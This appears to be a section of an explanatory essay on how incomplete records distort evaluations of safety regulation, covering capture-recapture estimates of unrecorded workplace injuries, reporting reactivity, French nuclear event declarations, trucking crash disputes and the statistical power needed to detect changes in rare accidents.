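In 2024, EPA issued a rule requiring makers of synthetic chemicals and polymers to do such fenceline monitoring at plants that handle any of six high-risk chemicals, as BIC Magazine's *Presidential exemptions for 11 Louisiana facilities from air pollution rules* explains. Most plants' compliance deadlines fell between July 2026 and July 2027. President Trump exempted 53 chemical manufacturers in 2025 and another 20 on July 13, 2026, two days before the first deadlines, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration gives 20 more facilities a break* (2026).

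The exemptions keep the plants under the older standards for two years. One justification given in the 2025 proclamation (Federal Register, 2025) was that the technology needed to comply with the rule was not commercially available. A former senior official in EPA's enforcement office had told ProPublica that methods for measuring hazardous air pollutants had become far more feasible since 1970, though few plants used them. The administration is also working to rewrite the rule (SEJ, *A Hard-Won Rule to Cut Chemical Plant Pollution Is Being Unraveled*, 2026).

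Exempt plants don't have to install the monitors that the new rule requires. A researcher who compared them with covered plants to measure the rule's effect would therefore often have measured concentrations for the covered plants and only the companies' own estimates for the exempt ones.

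## How many workplace injuries go unrecorded?

Employers compile the main US record of workplace injuries, much as factories estimate their own toxic releases. Injured workers can also claim benefits, which often creates a second record. Researchers can compare the two records to estimate how many injuries each one misses. A record's capture rate is the share of real events it includes. If capture rates differ between places, comparing recorded injury rates can make the safer place look more dangerous.

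### From an accident to a statistic

Companies with 11 or more workers generally have to keep an OSHA log of work injuries that need more than first aid. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of workplaces to report the injuries on their logs. It scales up the answers to estimate national and state injury rates.

A workers' compensation insurer or state fund pays for treatment and replaces part of the worker's wages, often after a waiting period of three to seven days, so the worker has a financial reason to make sure a claim is filed. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) points out that nobody loses benefits if the employer's log omits an injury. Employers may also fear that a high injury rate will bring an inspection.

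Employers also make honest mistakes. *An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016) describes interviews with employers in four states about how they would log a particular injury. A worker cuts his arm on a Friday, his doctor recommends two days off, and he returns for his next shift on Monday. The rules count calendar days, so the log should show two days away from work, but many employers got this wrong. Many also applied their state's workers' compensation rules to the federal log, which creates differences between states in a survey that is supposed to use one standard.

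### Estimating the cases on neither list

Capture-recapture comes from wildlife biology. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. For injuries, the survey and the compensation records serve as the two catches. Suppose these two sources contain the following cases from the same group of firms.

| | On the compensation list | Not on it |
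|---|---|---|
| **In the survey** | 48 | 12 |
| **Not in the survey** | 32 | unknown |

The survey caught 48 of the 80 compensation cases, or 60 per cent. If the lists are independent, meaning that an injury on one is no more likely than any other to be on the other, the survey also caught 60 per cent of all injuries. The estimated total is

$$N=\frac{60\times 80}{48}=100$$

The two lists together contain 92 injuries, so 8 are on neither.

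Independence is unlikely here. At some firms the same person handles both records, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either. Researchers express this dependence as an odds ratio: the odds that an injury in the survey is also on the compensation list, divided by the same odds for an injury that is not in the survey. The number on neither list is then

$$\text{odds ratio}\times\frac{12\times 32}{48}$$

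With an odds ratio of 3, 24 injuries are missing and the survey's capture rate falls from 60 to 52 per cent. With an odds ratio of 5, 40 are missing and the capture rate is 45 per cent. The three known numbers are the same in every case, so we can't tell from two lists alone how dependent they are.

Failed matches cause the opposite error. If misspelt names or wrong dates hide 8 of the 48 matches, the formula gives a total of 120 injuries and a capture rate of 50 per cent, which makes the survey look worse than it is. Compensation cases that employers aren't required to log have a similar effect.

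### How much the survey misses

Boden and Ozonoff linked individual cases in six states from 1998 to 2001, using injuries that kept people off work for longer than the state's waiting period. They estimated these capture rates:

| State | Survey, if lists are independent | Survey, if odds ratio is 5 | Compensation, if lists are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 76% | 71% | 91% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 53% | 65% |
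| Wisconsin | 65% | 53% | 75% |
| Oregon | 56% | 45% | 77% |
| Washington | 55% | 52% | 93% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 37% | 67% |

Even if the lists are independent, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries in the industries studied. For judging a state law, differences in the survey's capture rate between states matter more than the total. If the lists are independent, the capture rate is 13 points higher in Minnesota than in Washington. If they are dependent, with an odds ratio of 5 in both states, the gap shrinks to one point. An analyst correcting a comparison of the two states would therefore need to know how dependent the lists are in each state, which can't be determined from the lists alone.

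The undercount looks worse in Michigan. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues estimated that the survey caught about a third of cases with more than a week off work between 1999 and 2001. Some of the missing cases may not have been work injuries, because they included claims that employers disputed, while Boden and Ozonoff used only paid claims. Rosenman and his colleagues then assumed that the survey caught the same share of injuries of every severity, and estimated a total of about 869,000 a year, compared with an official figure of about 282,000. That total is less certain, because the survey may catch a different share of minor injuries.

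In *The law and incomplete database information as confounders in epidemiologic research* (2009), Oleinick and Zaidman argue that studies of unrecorded injuries exaggerate the problem because they misapply the rules on which cases count and rely on incomplete employer data. After adjusting for the rules, they found that Minnesota's survey count was only 10 to 16 per cent below the number of compensation cases.

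Two lists of similar length can contain different injuries, so comparing totals can miss omissions. In Boden and Ozonoff's Minnesota data, the survey had about 117,000 cases and the compensation system about 112,000, but only 76,000 were on both lists. The estimate of unrecorded injuries depends on whether the other cases are real omissions or the result of bad matching and different rules.

Two later studies suggest that most of the apparent omissions are real. In *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden tested Oleinick and Zaidman's objection in California. He removed compensation cases with a permanent disability but no sign of time off work, which employers may not have had to report as involving time off. The survey's estimated capture rate rose by about five percentage points but stayed below 50 per cent. In Washington, researchers asked employers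 about 171 compensation claims that seemed to be missing from the survey. Employers' mistakes accounted for about 60 per cent, and different rules or failed matches for 35 per cent.

The Washington sample wasn't designed to be representative, but it gives a rough idea of how many injuries go unrecorded. A separate study matched about 70 per cent of the state's eligible claims from 2002 to 2011 to the survey. If a third of the apparent omissions weren't real omissions, the true figure would be nearly 80 per cent. Both percentages leave out injuries for which nobody filed a claim.

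Many workplace injuries may go unrecorded. *Sociodemographic, Industry and Health Factors Associated With Underutilization of Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Wuellner and Bonauto, 2025) used a telephone survey of more than 31,000 Washington workers. Of those treated for a work injury or illness in the past year, only 51 per cent said workers' compensation had paid for the treatment. Boden and Ozonoff's estimate for the state was 93 per cent, but they counted only injuries with several days off work, and people are less likely to claim for milder ones. For 51 per cent to hold for their cases, the odds ratio would have to be about 36, far above the highest value Boden and Ozonoff tried. The difference in severity therefore probably explains much of the gap, though some workers with serious injuries don't claim either.

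The Bureau acknowledges an undercount in its own reviews, but they don't establish its size. Wiatrowski (2014) reports in *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* that estimates of the undercount from matching studies range from 20 to 70 per cent of cases. He adds that nobody knew whether the undercount changed over time or in response to regulation. Later evidence partly fills this gap, showing that Washington's undercount grew slightly from 2002 to 2011.

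Underreporting also varies by type of injury. Pierce, Nestoriak and Boden found in *Using Capture‐Recapture Analysis to Identify Factors Associated with Differential Reporting* that the survey in Wisconsin captured fractures better than carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist condition that is harder to trace to work. Even for conspicuous injuries, the recorded trend can be misleading. According to Safety News Alert's *State study finds 2.5 times the number of worker injuries*, researchers in Michigan used hospital and compensation records to count 3,137 crushing injuries from 2013 to 2015, while the Bureau reported 1,260. The official rate fell while the researchers' rate rose. The two counts may not cover exactly the same injuries, but an evaluation of a law passed in those years could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which count it used.

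### Electronic reporting

OSHA now collects injury records directly from many workplaces. Workplaces with at least 250 employees must submit an annual summary unless their industry is exempt, and those with 20 to 249 employees must submit one if their industry is listed, according to OSHA Law Blog's *Fast Approaching Deadline OSHA Injury and Illness Data Due March 2 2026* (2026). Since 2024, some workplaces have also had to submit details of individual cases. OSHA's public *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data* files include 2025 injuries that employers reported by mid-March 2026.

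These files identify individual workplaces, so researchers can follow the same ones before and after a law. But the data come from the employers' logs, so any injury missing from a log is also missing from the files.

Enforcement focuses on whether employers submit the forms. Each week, OSHA staff compare open inspections with a list of workplaces that may not have sent their summary, according to a March memo, *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Non-Responder Enforcement Program* (Gilmore and Jillings 2026). OSHA isn't drawing up a similar list for the case details. Its power to punish omissions from the log is also limited, because a federal appeals court ruled that it can't cite an employer more than six months after the employer failed to record an injury. OSHA had previously issued such citations for up to five years.

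### More recorded injuries, fewer deaths

Deaths are much harder to leave out of the statistics because the Bureau counts them in a separate census. It created the census after a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report showed that its survey missed half of acute work-related deaths. Census staff use death certificates, police and coroners' reports and news stories, averaging four documents per death. Wiatrowski explains that the Bureau can't easily do this for other injuries because there are far more of them, with nearly 4 million recordable injuries and illnesses in 2011 compared with fewer than 5,000 deaths a year, and because medical records often lack information about whether an injury happened at work.

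In construction, states with higher recorded injury rates tend to have lower fatality rates, the opposite of what we would expect if recorded injuries were a good guide to danger. Mendeloff and Burns (2013), in *States with low non‐fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice‐versa*, found a correlation between the two rates of −0.30 to −0.70 across states in data from 2003 to 2008. Mendeloff and Gray (2020), in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, found a correlation of −0.37 across 24 states from 1996 to 2014. Georgia's builders reported half as many injuries per worker as Wisconsin's, but their fatality rate was 2.5 times as high.

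Mendeloff and Gray think that employers who suppress injury reports are often less committed to safety. Compensation rules probably also lead to underreporting. Recorded injury rates are 30 to 40 per cent lower in states that make workers wait seven days for benefits than in states with a three-day wait. A worker who expects no money for the first week has less reason to report an injury or take time off, so managers learn less about what is hurting people.

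Deaths and lesser injuries often have different causes, but that alone would suggest a correlation near zero, not a negative one. Mendeloff and Gray also excluded most transport deaths and all deaths from violence, and the correlation was stronger among specialist contractors than in construction as a whole. However, with only 24 states, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.37 about 7 or 8 times in 100. When Mendeloff and Burns compared fatal with non-fatal falls from heights, the negative correlation was much smaller, so different mixes of hazards may explain part of the pattern. Even if the correlation were zero, the recorded injury rate would be a poor guide to which states are safer.

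Unrecorded injuries affected a 1999 dispute over planning mandates. Opponents of a bill to require workplace safety and health programmes noted that California, Washington and Oregon already had such laws and had above-average rates of lost-workday injuries. But all three states had fatality rates well below the national average.

When states record different shares of their injuries, comparing their official rates can reverse the true ranking. Suppose that states with a programme law have 8 real injuries per 100 workers and record 70 per cent of them, while other states have 10 and record 50 per cent. The official rates are then 5.6 and 5.0, so the states with the law appear to have an injury rate 12 per cent higher when their real rate is 20 per cent lower. Boden and Ozonoff estimate that 76 per cent of injuries are recorded in West Virginia and 51 per cent in New Mexico. With those shares,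 West Virginia's real injury rate would have to be a third lower than New Mexico's for their official rates to match.

States with few construction deaths and many recorded injuries also tended to have stronger unions, higher wages, better benefits and more inspections, according to RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012). Any of these could have prevented deaths, and some could also have made a programme law more likely to pass, so the low fatality rates don't prove that the programme laws worked.

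As with toxic releases, unequal capture rates don't distort percentage changes if each rate stays constant. But the rates can shift when states change their compensation rules. Boden and Ozonoff cite earlier research in which laws that made claims harder to file cut the survey's count of injuries with days away from work by 10 per cent. If a state passed one of those laws in the same year as a planning mandate, the mandate could appear to have prevented injuries that still happened but went unrecorded. A safety programme may also change what workers report.

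Counting only deaths would avoid most of the underreporting, but there are too few deaths for most studies. A state that averages 25 construction deaths a year could easily have 18 one year and 32 the next without any change in the danger. The effect of a law that prevented one death in ten would be too small to distinguish from that variation, so researchers usually fall back on injury data.

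## Can a safety programme change what gets reported?

The number of injuries in a record depends on how many happen and on the capture rate:

$$\text{recorded events}=\text{true events}\times\text{capture rate}$$

Percentage changes in recorded harms are reliable only if the capture rate, the share of harms that get recorded, stays constant. A planning mandate can raise that rate by teaching staff to recognise and report hazards. When the law or programme under study changes the capture rate, this is called reporting reactivity.

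Suppose a safety programme prevents a fifth of injuries and also makes workers more willing to report the rest.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True injuries | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Capture rate | 50% | 70% | +40% |
| Recorded injuries | 50 | 56 | +12% |

An evaluator who sees only the recorded injuries in the bottom row will conclude that the programme did harm. If the capture rate had risen only from 50 to 62.5 per cent, recorded injuries would not have changed, and the whole improvement would have been hidden. If recorded injuries stay at 50 in firms without the programme, difference-in-differences also gives a rise of 12 per cent, because the programme changed reporting only at the firms that had it.

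A programme can also appear to reduce injuries when it only reduces reporting. Suppose injuries stay at 100, but managers now get a bonus for a low injury rate and the capture rate drops from 50 to 35 per cent. Recorded injuries then fall by 30 per cent. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999) raises this concern about safety incentive schemes, which typically reward supervisors and workers for reducing injury rates. Such a scheme could make work more dangerous, because managers can't fix hazards they don't know about.

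Whether a law raises or lowers the capture rate depends partly on what it does to the cost of reporting and the cost of hiding. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, set this out in a model of a plant manager. Let a be the cost to the manager of reporting an event, and p the expected penalty for each further event that an audit would reveal. In the simplest case, where an audit is equally likely to uncover any share of the year's events, the manager does best to report a share of

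$$1-\frac{a}{p}$$

provided that the manager has noticed that many. If reporting costs 1 and the expected penalty is 2, the manager reports half of all events. Raising the penalty to 4 increases the share to 75 per cent, while raising the cost of reporting to 1.5 instead cuts it to 25 per cent. Both changes also make events more expensive for the manager and so encourage prevention. A law that makes reporting costlier therefore reduces the record for two reasons, only one of which is better safety. With a law that makes hiding costlier, prevention reduces the record and honesty increases it, so the total could go either way.

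### What happens when organisations encourage reports

*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) followed an anonymous firm of 1,400 people for two years. At first, operators had to report incidents to their line manager, who usually responded with a reprimand or extra training. About six months into the study, the firm let them report confidentially to a safety team of fellow operators instead. The number of reports went up, but Dekker and Laursen don't say by how much, and they had no comparison firm.

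Under the old system, operators who feared punishment still reported their incidents because they expected others to notice them. They confessed to an "error" quickly and with as little detail as possible, which closed the matter. One admitted giving an untrue account with the line manager's encouragement. After the change, reports described the pressures and conflicting goals behind an incident. An evaluator who counted incidents attributed to "human error" might have seen a large fall even if operators were making as many mistakes as before.

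In interviews, operators said they had become more willing to report mainly because they felt they could make a difference, and less because they no longer feared punishment. If that is typical, a planning mandate that involves workers in finding hazards could raise the capture rate even at firms that had never punished anyone for reporting.

A large Japanese hospital encouraged reporting for much longer. *Implementation strategies for the patient safety reporting system* (Koike, Ito and colleagues, 2022) identified 74 measures that helped establish its system, including simpler forms, a no-blame policy and an annual award for reporting. Between 2004 and 2019, staff numbers grew by about 80 per cent and monthly admissions by about half, but reports grew much faster, reaching about 14,000 a year. The main increases followed bursts of new measures in 2007 and 2016.

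In *Change in the Number of Patient Safety Reports* (2022), the same team sorted 96,332 of the reports by severity. Reports of near misses and harmless incidents increased first, relative to the number of staff. Reports of harm that needed treatment increased only in the last few years. Reports in the most severe categories, which cover deaths, permanent disorders and cases needing intensive care, did not change significantly.

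Koike and colleagues interpret this sequence as a maturing safety culture, in which staff first got used to reporting harmless incidents and later overcame their fear of reporting harmful ones. That is plausible, but the later rise could also mean that more patients were being harmed, perhaps because the hospital was treating sicker people. The team also chose its three periods partly by when reports had increased, so the differences in totals are unsurprising. The number of severe incidents stayed steady, which is some evidence against a general decline in safety, but there were too few to rule one out.

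*Improving Incident Reporting in a Hospital-Based Radiation Oncology Department* describes a department where the average number of reported incidents rose from 1.8 to 9.3 a month during a six-month training programme. The training is unlikely to have made radiotherapy five times as dangerous, so the rise probably came mostly from staff reporting a larger share of incidents.

### Safety climate and silence

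Safety climate is what workers think their employer's real attitude to safety is, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, Tahira Probst and colleagues found that workers left 81 per cent of eligible injuries unreported in organisations with a poor climate, against 47 per cent in those with a good one. The capture rates, meaning the shares of injuries that were reported, were therefore 19 and 53 per cent. If a planning mandate moved a firm from the first group to the second, and its capture rate rose to match, true injuries would have to fall by 64 per cent to keep the recorded number level.

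A later study by Probst and Estrada, which the National Academies cite in a report on airports, found that workers whose supervisors enforced safety policies had far fewer accidents and reported all of them. Where enforcement was lax or the safety climate was poor, workers left more than three accidents unreported for every one they reported. A lax workplace could therefore have four times as many accidents as a strict one but the same number on record.

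These studies compare different workplaces or workers, so they don't prove that improving the safety climate would make people report more. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, avoided differences in formal policy by surveying 872 nurses at one Chinese hospital. The nurses recalled 747 exposures in the previous year and had not reported half of them. Among exposed nurses, those who rated the hospital's safety climate higher were less likely to have left an exposure unreported. Those who knew little or nothing about the reporting procedure were 56 per cent more likely to have left one unreported, after adjustment for other differences.

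The survey can't establish causes either, since a nurse who had a bad experience with a report might think worse of the climate afterwards. But a firm can easily teach the reporting procedure. One airport in the National Academies report received more incident reports after it trained its staff, and concluded that people had not known what to report or how.

### Declared events at French nuclear plants

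French nuclear plant managers must declare any event that meets the safety authority's criteria for significance, and in Bizet and colleagues' data they declare an average of about 13 a year per reactor. A 2006 law requires local governments to fund commissions that question plant managers and inform residents. The commissions can't fine anyone. Their annual budgets ranged from about €4,000 to €198,000, so the richer ones could hire independent experts, while some could barely afford two meetings a year.

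Reactors whose commission had a budget above €100,000 had 10.6 declared events a year, compared with 13.5 where the budget was below €50,000. Close monitoring might have made the plants with better-funded commissions safer, or commissions facing secretive managers might have asked for more money.

To deal with this, Bizet and colleagues used an instrumental variable, the error in each local government's forecast of its own revenue two years earlier. An unexpected surplus tends to increase the commission's budget, and they assume it has no other connection with what happens at the reactor. Using 234 reactor-years from 2008 to 2015, they estimated that an extra €1,000 for the commission increased declared events by about 1 per cent. Their abstract gives €2,000 for the same increase, which is close to the result from their model when it doesn't compare each reactor with itself over time. The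 standard error in the October 2017 version gives a 95 per cent confidence interval that just includes zero.

An increase in declarations could still mean more honesty or more events. Automatic shutdowns help separate the two because they cut a reactor's electricity output at once, so a manager can't hide them. Bizet and colleagues found no significant change in shutdowns, or in the output that reactors lost to breakdowns and unplanned maintenance. They concluded that the commissions had made managers more honest without making them take more care. A later version, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (2020), uses records back to 1978, and its abstract also reports little or no direct effect on safety.

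The shutdown test can't rule out that events became more common. Reactors averaged fewer than one automatic shutdown a year, and an extra €1,000 was estimated to raise that number by about 0.6 per cent. This estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from zero or from the 1 per cent rise in all declarations.

Unplanned uses of safeguard systems, which the authority also considers hard to conceal, fell significantly as budgets rose. The estimated effect is so large that a budget increase of about €7,500 would eliminate them. Bizet and colleagues call this effect small, although these events occur only about once every five years per reactor. An effect this large more likely means that the estimates are unstable than that safety improved. An early abstract, Bizet's *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, even reported that larger budgets led to significantly fewer declared incidents.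 The study is a good example of how to look for reporting reactivity, but its evidence that monitoring left safety unchanged is fairly weak.

### Letting firms say which accidents count

An accident record can become biased even if it is complete and nobody lies. In 2017, US regulators began letting trucking companies dispute their responsibility for certain kinds of crash, such as being hit from behind. Scott and Balthrop (2021), in *The consequences of self‐reporting biases*, found that large for-hire firms were over 40 times as likely as independent drivers to report that they were not at fault, after controlling for time, place and weather. Large firms looked 25 per cent safer relative to independent drivers when the comparison used at-fault accidents instead of all accidents.

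Suppose, for example, that large firms and independent drivers each have 100 crashes, with the same number unavoidable in each group. The large firms successfully dispute 26 of theirs, and the independents fewer than one. The record then shows 74 at-fault crashes for the large firms and just over 99 for the independents, though both groups drive equally well. Scott and Balthrop attribute the gap in disputes to large firms' better technology and knowledge of the rules, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Shows Unintended Consequences of the Crash Preventability Program* (2020).

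Scott and Balthrop found that at-fault accidents predicted future accidents no better than all accidents did, even though removing unavoidable crashes ought to make the record a better guide to a firm's safety. Lockridge (2020) reports in *Non-Preventable Crashes Will No Longer Be Counted Against Trucking Companies* that the programme became permanent in 2020.

Planning mandates could create a similar bias. A firm that has to analyse its incidents will probably employ someone who knows the reporting rules and can argue that a leak was too small to count or that a contractor caused it. If firms outside the mandate have no such person, an evaluator who counts only "preventable" or "reportable" incidents may find a benefit that comes only from how incidents were classified. Scott and Balthrop recommend keeping disputed crashes on the record with a note, so that researchers can include or exclude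 them, and checking a sample of the crashes that nobody disputed.

### Separating safety from reporting

One remedy is to study outcomes that are hard to hide, such as deaths or reactor shutdowns, but these are usually rare. This approach also assumes that the programme affects them in the same way as other events. A programme that teaches workers to lift heavy loads properly may prevent hundreds of back injuries and no deaths, so a study that counted only deaths would miss this benefit.

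Evaluators can measure the capture rate directly by using a second source. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that workers' compensation records contain 40 of the injuries before the programme and 32 afterwards. If the employer's log includes 20 of the first 40 and 22 of the later 32, its capture rate has risen from 50 to about 69 per cent. Dividing the recorded injuries by these rates gives 100 injuries before and 81 after, which is close to the true numbers.

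Like other capture-recapture estimates, this one assumes that the two lists are independent. If they aren't, a percentage comparison may still work as long as the programme doesn't change how dependent they are. But a firm that appoints a safety officer may have that person fill in both forms. More injuries will then appear on both lists, the log's capture rate will seem to rise more than it did, and the programme will appear to have prevented injuries that still happened.

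An anonymous survey like the one Tang and colleagues used could also serve as a second source. Using one means assuming that the programme doesn't change what people remember or regard as an injury, which is doubtful if the programme includes training on what counts as an injury.

Evaluators can also look at the ratio of minor to serious reports. If staff nearly always report serious events, a rise in only minor reports suggests that the capture rate has gone up, as it probably did in the early years at the Japanese hospital. *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital* describes a South African hospital with only 200 reports in three years. Of these, 72.5 per cent involved harm and 9.5 per cent were near misses, as one would expect if most minor incidents went unreported.

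This reasoning assumes that the true ratio stays the same. Say that a plant records 200 minor events and 10 serious ones, a ratio of 20 to 1. The ratio becomes 40 to 1 if staff report twice as many minor events, but also if the plant prevents half of the serious ones and reporting doesn't change. The counts themselves can help to tell these cases apart, but with only ten serious events, a fall to five could easily be luck. (Whether minor events help to predict disasters is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

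Auditors can estimate the capture rate by comparing an employer's log with medical files and interviews at a sample of workplaces. They need to use the same methods at covered and uncovered firms, before and after the law, and be able to find what the firm left out. An audit can itself change reporting, though Bizet and colleagues cite a Norwegian field experiment in which specific deterrence such as fines increased self-reporting but more frequent audits did not. They also cite an Indian trial in which removing auditors' conflicts of interest led firms to comply more and do more to reduce pollution. An auditor whom the firm chooses and pays may therefore be a poor check on its records.

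### Modelling occurrence and detection together

Researchers who have only one record can try to estimate incidents and reporting together, a method called detection-controlled estimation. Jablonowski and Tolle, in *The Impacts of Supervisor Attributes and Supervision-Related Policies*, applied it to nine of Shell's onshore drilling rigs in the United States. In an invented example they use to illustrate the problem, 14 of 100 outcomes are incidents, and workers report 10 of them. The record shows 90 outcomes without an incident, but 4 of these are unreported incidents.

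Their model has one equation for how many incidents happen while a rig drills a well and another for whether anyone reports them. It assumes that incidents follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a given average rate, and that workers report either all of a well's incidents or none. If the average is λ incidents per well and r is the chance that workers report them, the share of wells with nothing on record is

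$$e^{-\lambda}+(1-e^{-\lambda})(1-r)$$

If wells average 1.5 incidents each, 22 per cent should have none. If workers stay silent at 30 per cent of the wells that have incidents, about 46 per cent of all wells will have an empty record. The model uses the excess of empty records and the counts from the other wells to estimate how many incidents went unreported.

But the same pattern would appear if workers reported everything and 30 per cent of wells were so easy to drill that nothing could go wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers need data on something that affects incidents but not reporting, or the reverse. Jablonowski and Tolle expected, for example, that a long gap between wells would make incidents more likely without affecting whether workers report them. Such assumptions are hard to check, and a planning mandate probably affects both incidents and reporting.

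The all-or-nothing assumption matters even more. If workers instead leave out 30 per cent of incidents at random, the recorded incidents follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.05, just as they would on a safer rig where workers reported everything. There is no excess of empty records, so nobody can tell from the counts alone that incidents are missing. The model also assumes that nobody reports an incident that didn't happen. It is most useful for checking whether a result still holds if workers fail to report incidents in a particular way.

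If none of these methods is possible, an evaluator can at least show how much the answer depends on the capture rate. In the opening example, recorded injuries rose by 12 per cent. True injuries rose by 12 per cent if the capture rate stayed the same, didn't change if the capture rate rose by 12 per cent, and fell by 20 per cent if it rose by 40 per cent. Measuring the capture rate before and after the law would narrow this range. Researchers can sometimes link old records years later, but they can't ask workers about minor injuries the workers have forgotten.

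## How much data would it take to detect a change in rare accidents?

The Transportation Research Board committee warned that even a complete record of accidents may contain too few to show whether a law worked. A simple model shows how long an evaluator might have to wait for enough data.

### How many quiet years would it take?

Suppose that disasters happen independently of one another at an average rate of λ a year. If we divide each year into k short intervals, the chance of a disaster in any one interval is λ/k, and the chance of getting through n years without one is

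$$\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{k}\right)^{kn}\approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

The approximation improves as the intervals get shorter, and the right-hand side is the Poisson model's formula for the probability of zero events. By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce a record with no events less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so n years without an event are compatible with any rate up to about 3/n per year.

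This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read about, or have themselves achieved, a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death may still have a death rate of up to 3 per cent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If a record captures only a share c of events, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(cn), so if the record misses half of them, the true rate could be as high as 6/n.

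If disasters happen once a decade, it takes 30 quiet years before silence alone suggests that the rate has fallen.

| Quiet years | Chance if the law did nothing | Chance if it halved the rate | Chance if it cut the rate by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 37% | 82% |
| 30 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

If a law halves the rate of disasters, the chance of 30 years without one is only 22 per cent. Usually at least one disaster will happen in that time even though the law is working, and the chance of one in the first ten years is 39 per cent.

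These figures assume that we know the old rate, but "once a decade" may come from only three disasters in 30 years. Three events are compatible with a true rate from about once in 3 years to once in 48. If the rate did not change, each of the three was equally likely to fall in the 30 years before the law or the 30 years after it, so all three would fall before it one time in eight, which is too often to rule out luck. The chance would drop below 5 per cent only with at least five disasters before the law and none after it. Even that would be weaker evidence than it appears if a disaster prompted the law, because the earlier period is then certain to contain at least one.

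The calculation also assumes that someone would be around to record a disaster. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this assumption fails for human extinction. People never find human extinction in their own past, however high the risk was, so they may underestimate the risk. The three researchers called this effect the anthropic shadow. Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that it biases the estimate. One reply is that we probably wouldn't have survived if the risk had been high, so our survival is evidence that it was low. The dispute doesn't affect estimates for refineries or drilling rigs, because people are still around to record those disasters.

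### Comparing covered and uncovered plants

With a comparison group, the evaluator does not need to know the old accident rate, but both groups must have enough accidents. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, and count an effect as detected if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

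Suppose that two groups have equal numbers of plants, and that a law halves the accident rate in one of them. If the comparison group can expect m accidents during the study, the covered group can expect m/2. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains a shortcut that uses square roots, because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever its average. The calculation takes three steps:

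1. The difference between the two square roots has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71.
2. To be statistically significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard deviations. For that to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard deviations larger still, which makes 2.8 in all, or 1.98.
3. The true difference is therefore

$$\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{m/2}=0.293\sqrt{m}=1.98$$

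which gives m ≈ 46. The study needs about 46 expected accidents in the comparison group and 23 in the covered group. Two formulas in Cundill and Alexander (2015), *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, give 47 and 49, so the answer doesn't depend much on the shortcut.

At one accident per 1,000 plant-years, 1,000 plants have one accident a year on average. With 1,000 plants in each group, the study would take about 46 years. It would take about 220 years if the law cut accidents by only a quarter, and roughly 8 if it cut them by 90 per cent. With 100 plants in each group, each study would take ten times as long. The effect of a law that covers only a few companies, as laws on AI safety plans do, would be much harder still to detect.

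Adding more uncovered plants, even an unlimited number, would only halve the time needed to detect a 50 per cent reduction, from 46 years to 23, because the covered group's accident count would still vary by chance.

The 46 years are also a minimum, since real accidents often bunch together, perhaps because plants run too hard during a boom. If bunching raises the variance of the comparison group's yearly count from the 1 predicted by the Poisson model to 1.5, one of Cundill and Alexander's formulas gives about 65 years, compared with 49 without bunching. Over such a period, plants will change owners, equipment and products, which makes it harder to argue that the two groups would have stayed on parallel paths without the law.

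Nuclear power has accident rates close to those in this example. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated that the world's reactors have about one accident a year that costs at least $20 million. At that rate, detecting a halving after the 2011 Fukushima disaster would take about 46 years of data from before the disaster and another 46 from after it. Wheatley and his colleagues thought it was too early to judge whether the industry had become safer since Fukushima.

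### What a weak study can and can't show

Suppose researchers can't wait 46 years and stop when the expected number of accidents in the comparison group is only 10. If the law halves the accident rate, they have about a 26 per cent chance of a significant result, so about three in four such studies will fail to detect this large effect.

A result that isn't significant is therefore poor evidence that a law has no effect. If researchers count 10 accidents in the comparison group and 5 in the covered group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from an 83 per cent fall to a 46 per cent rise, so the data are compatible with a law that greatly reduces accidents, has no effect or increases them. The same caution applies to the finding that outside audits made no significant difference to accidents under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. A large study can provide evidence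 that an effect is small, but only if its confidence interval excludes every effect big enough to matter.

Significant results from weak studies tend to exaggerate the effect. With 10 accidents in the comparison group, the difference is significant only if the covered group has 3 or fewer (2 or fewer by an exact test). The apparent reduction is then at least 70 per cent, although the true reduction is 50 per cent. The researchers may have done nothing wrong, but anyone who looks only at significant results will see mostly studies that overestimated the reduction by chance.

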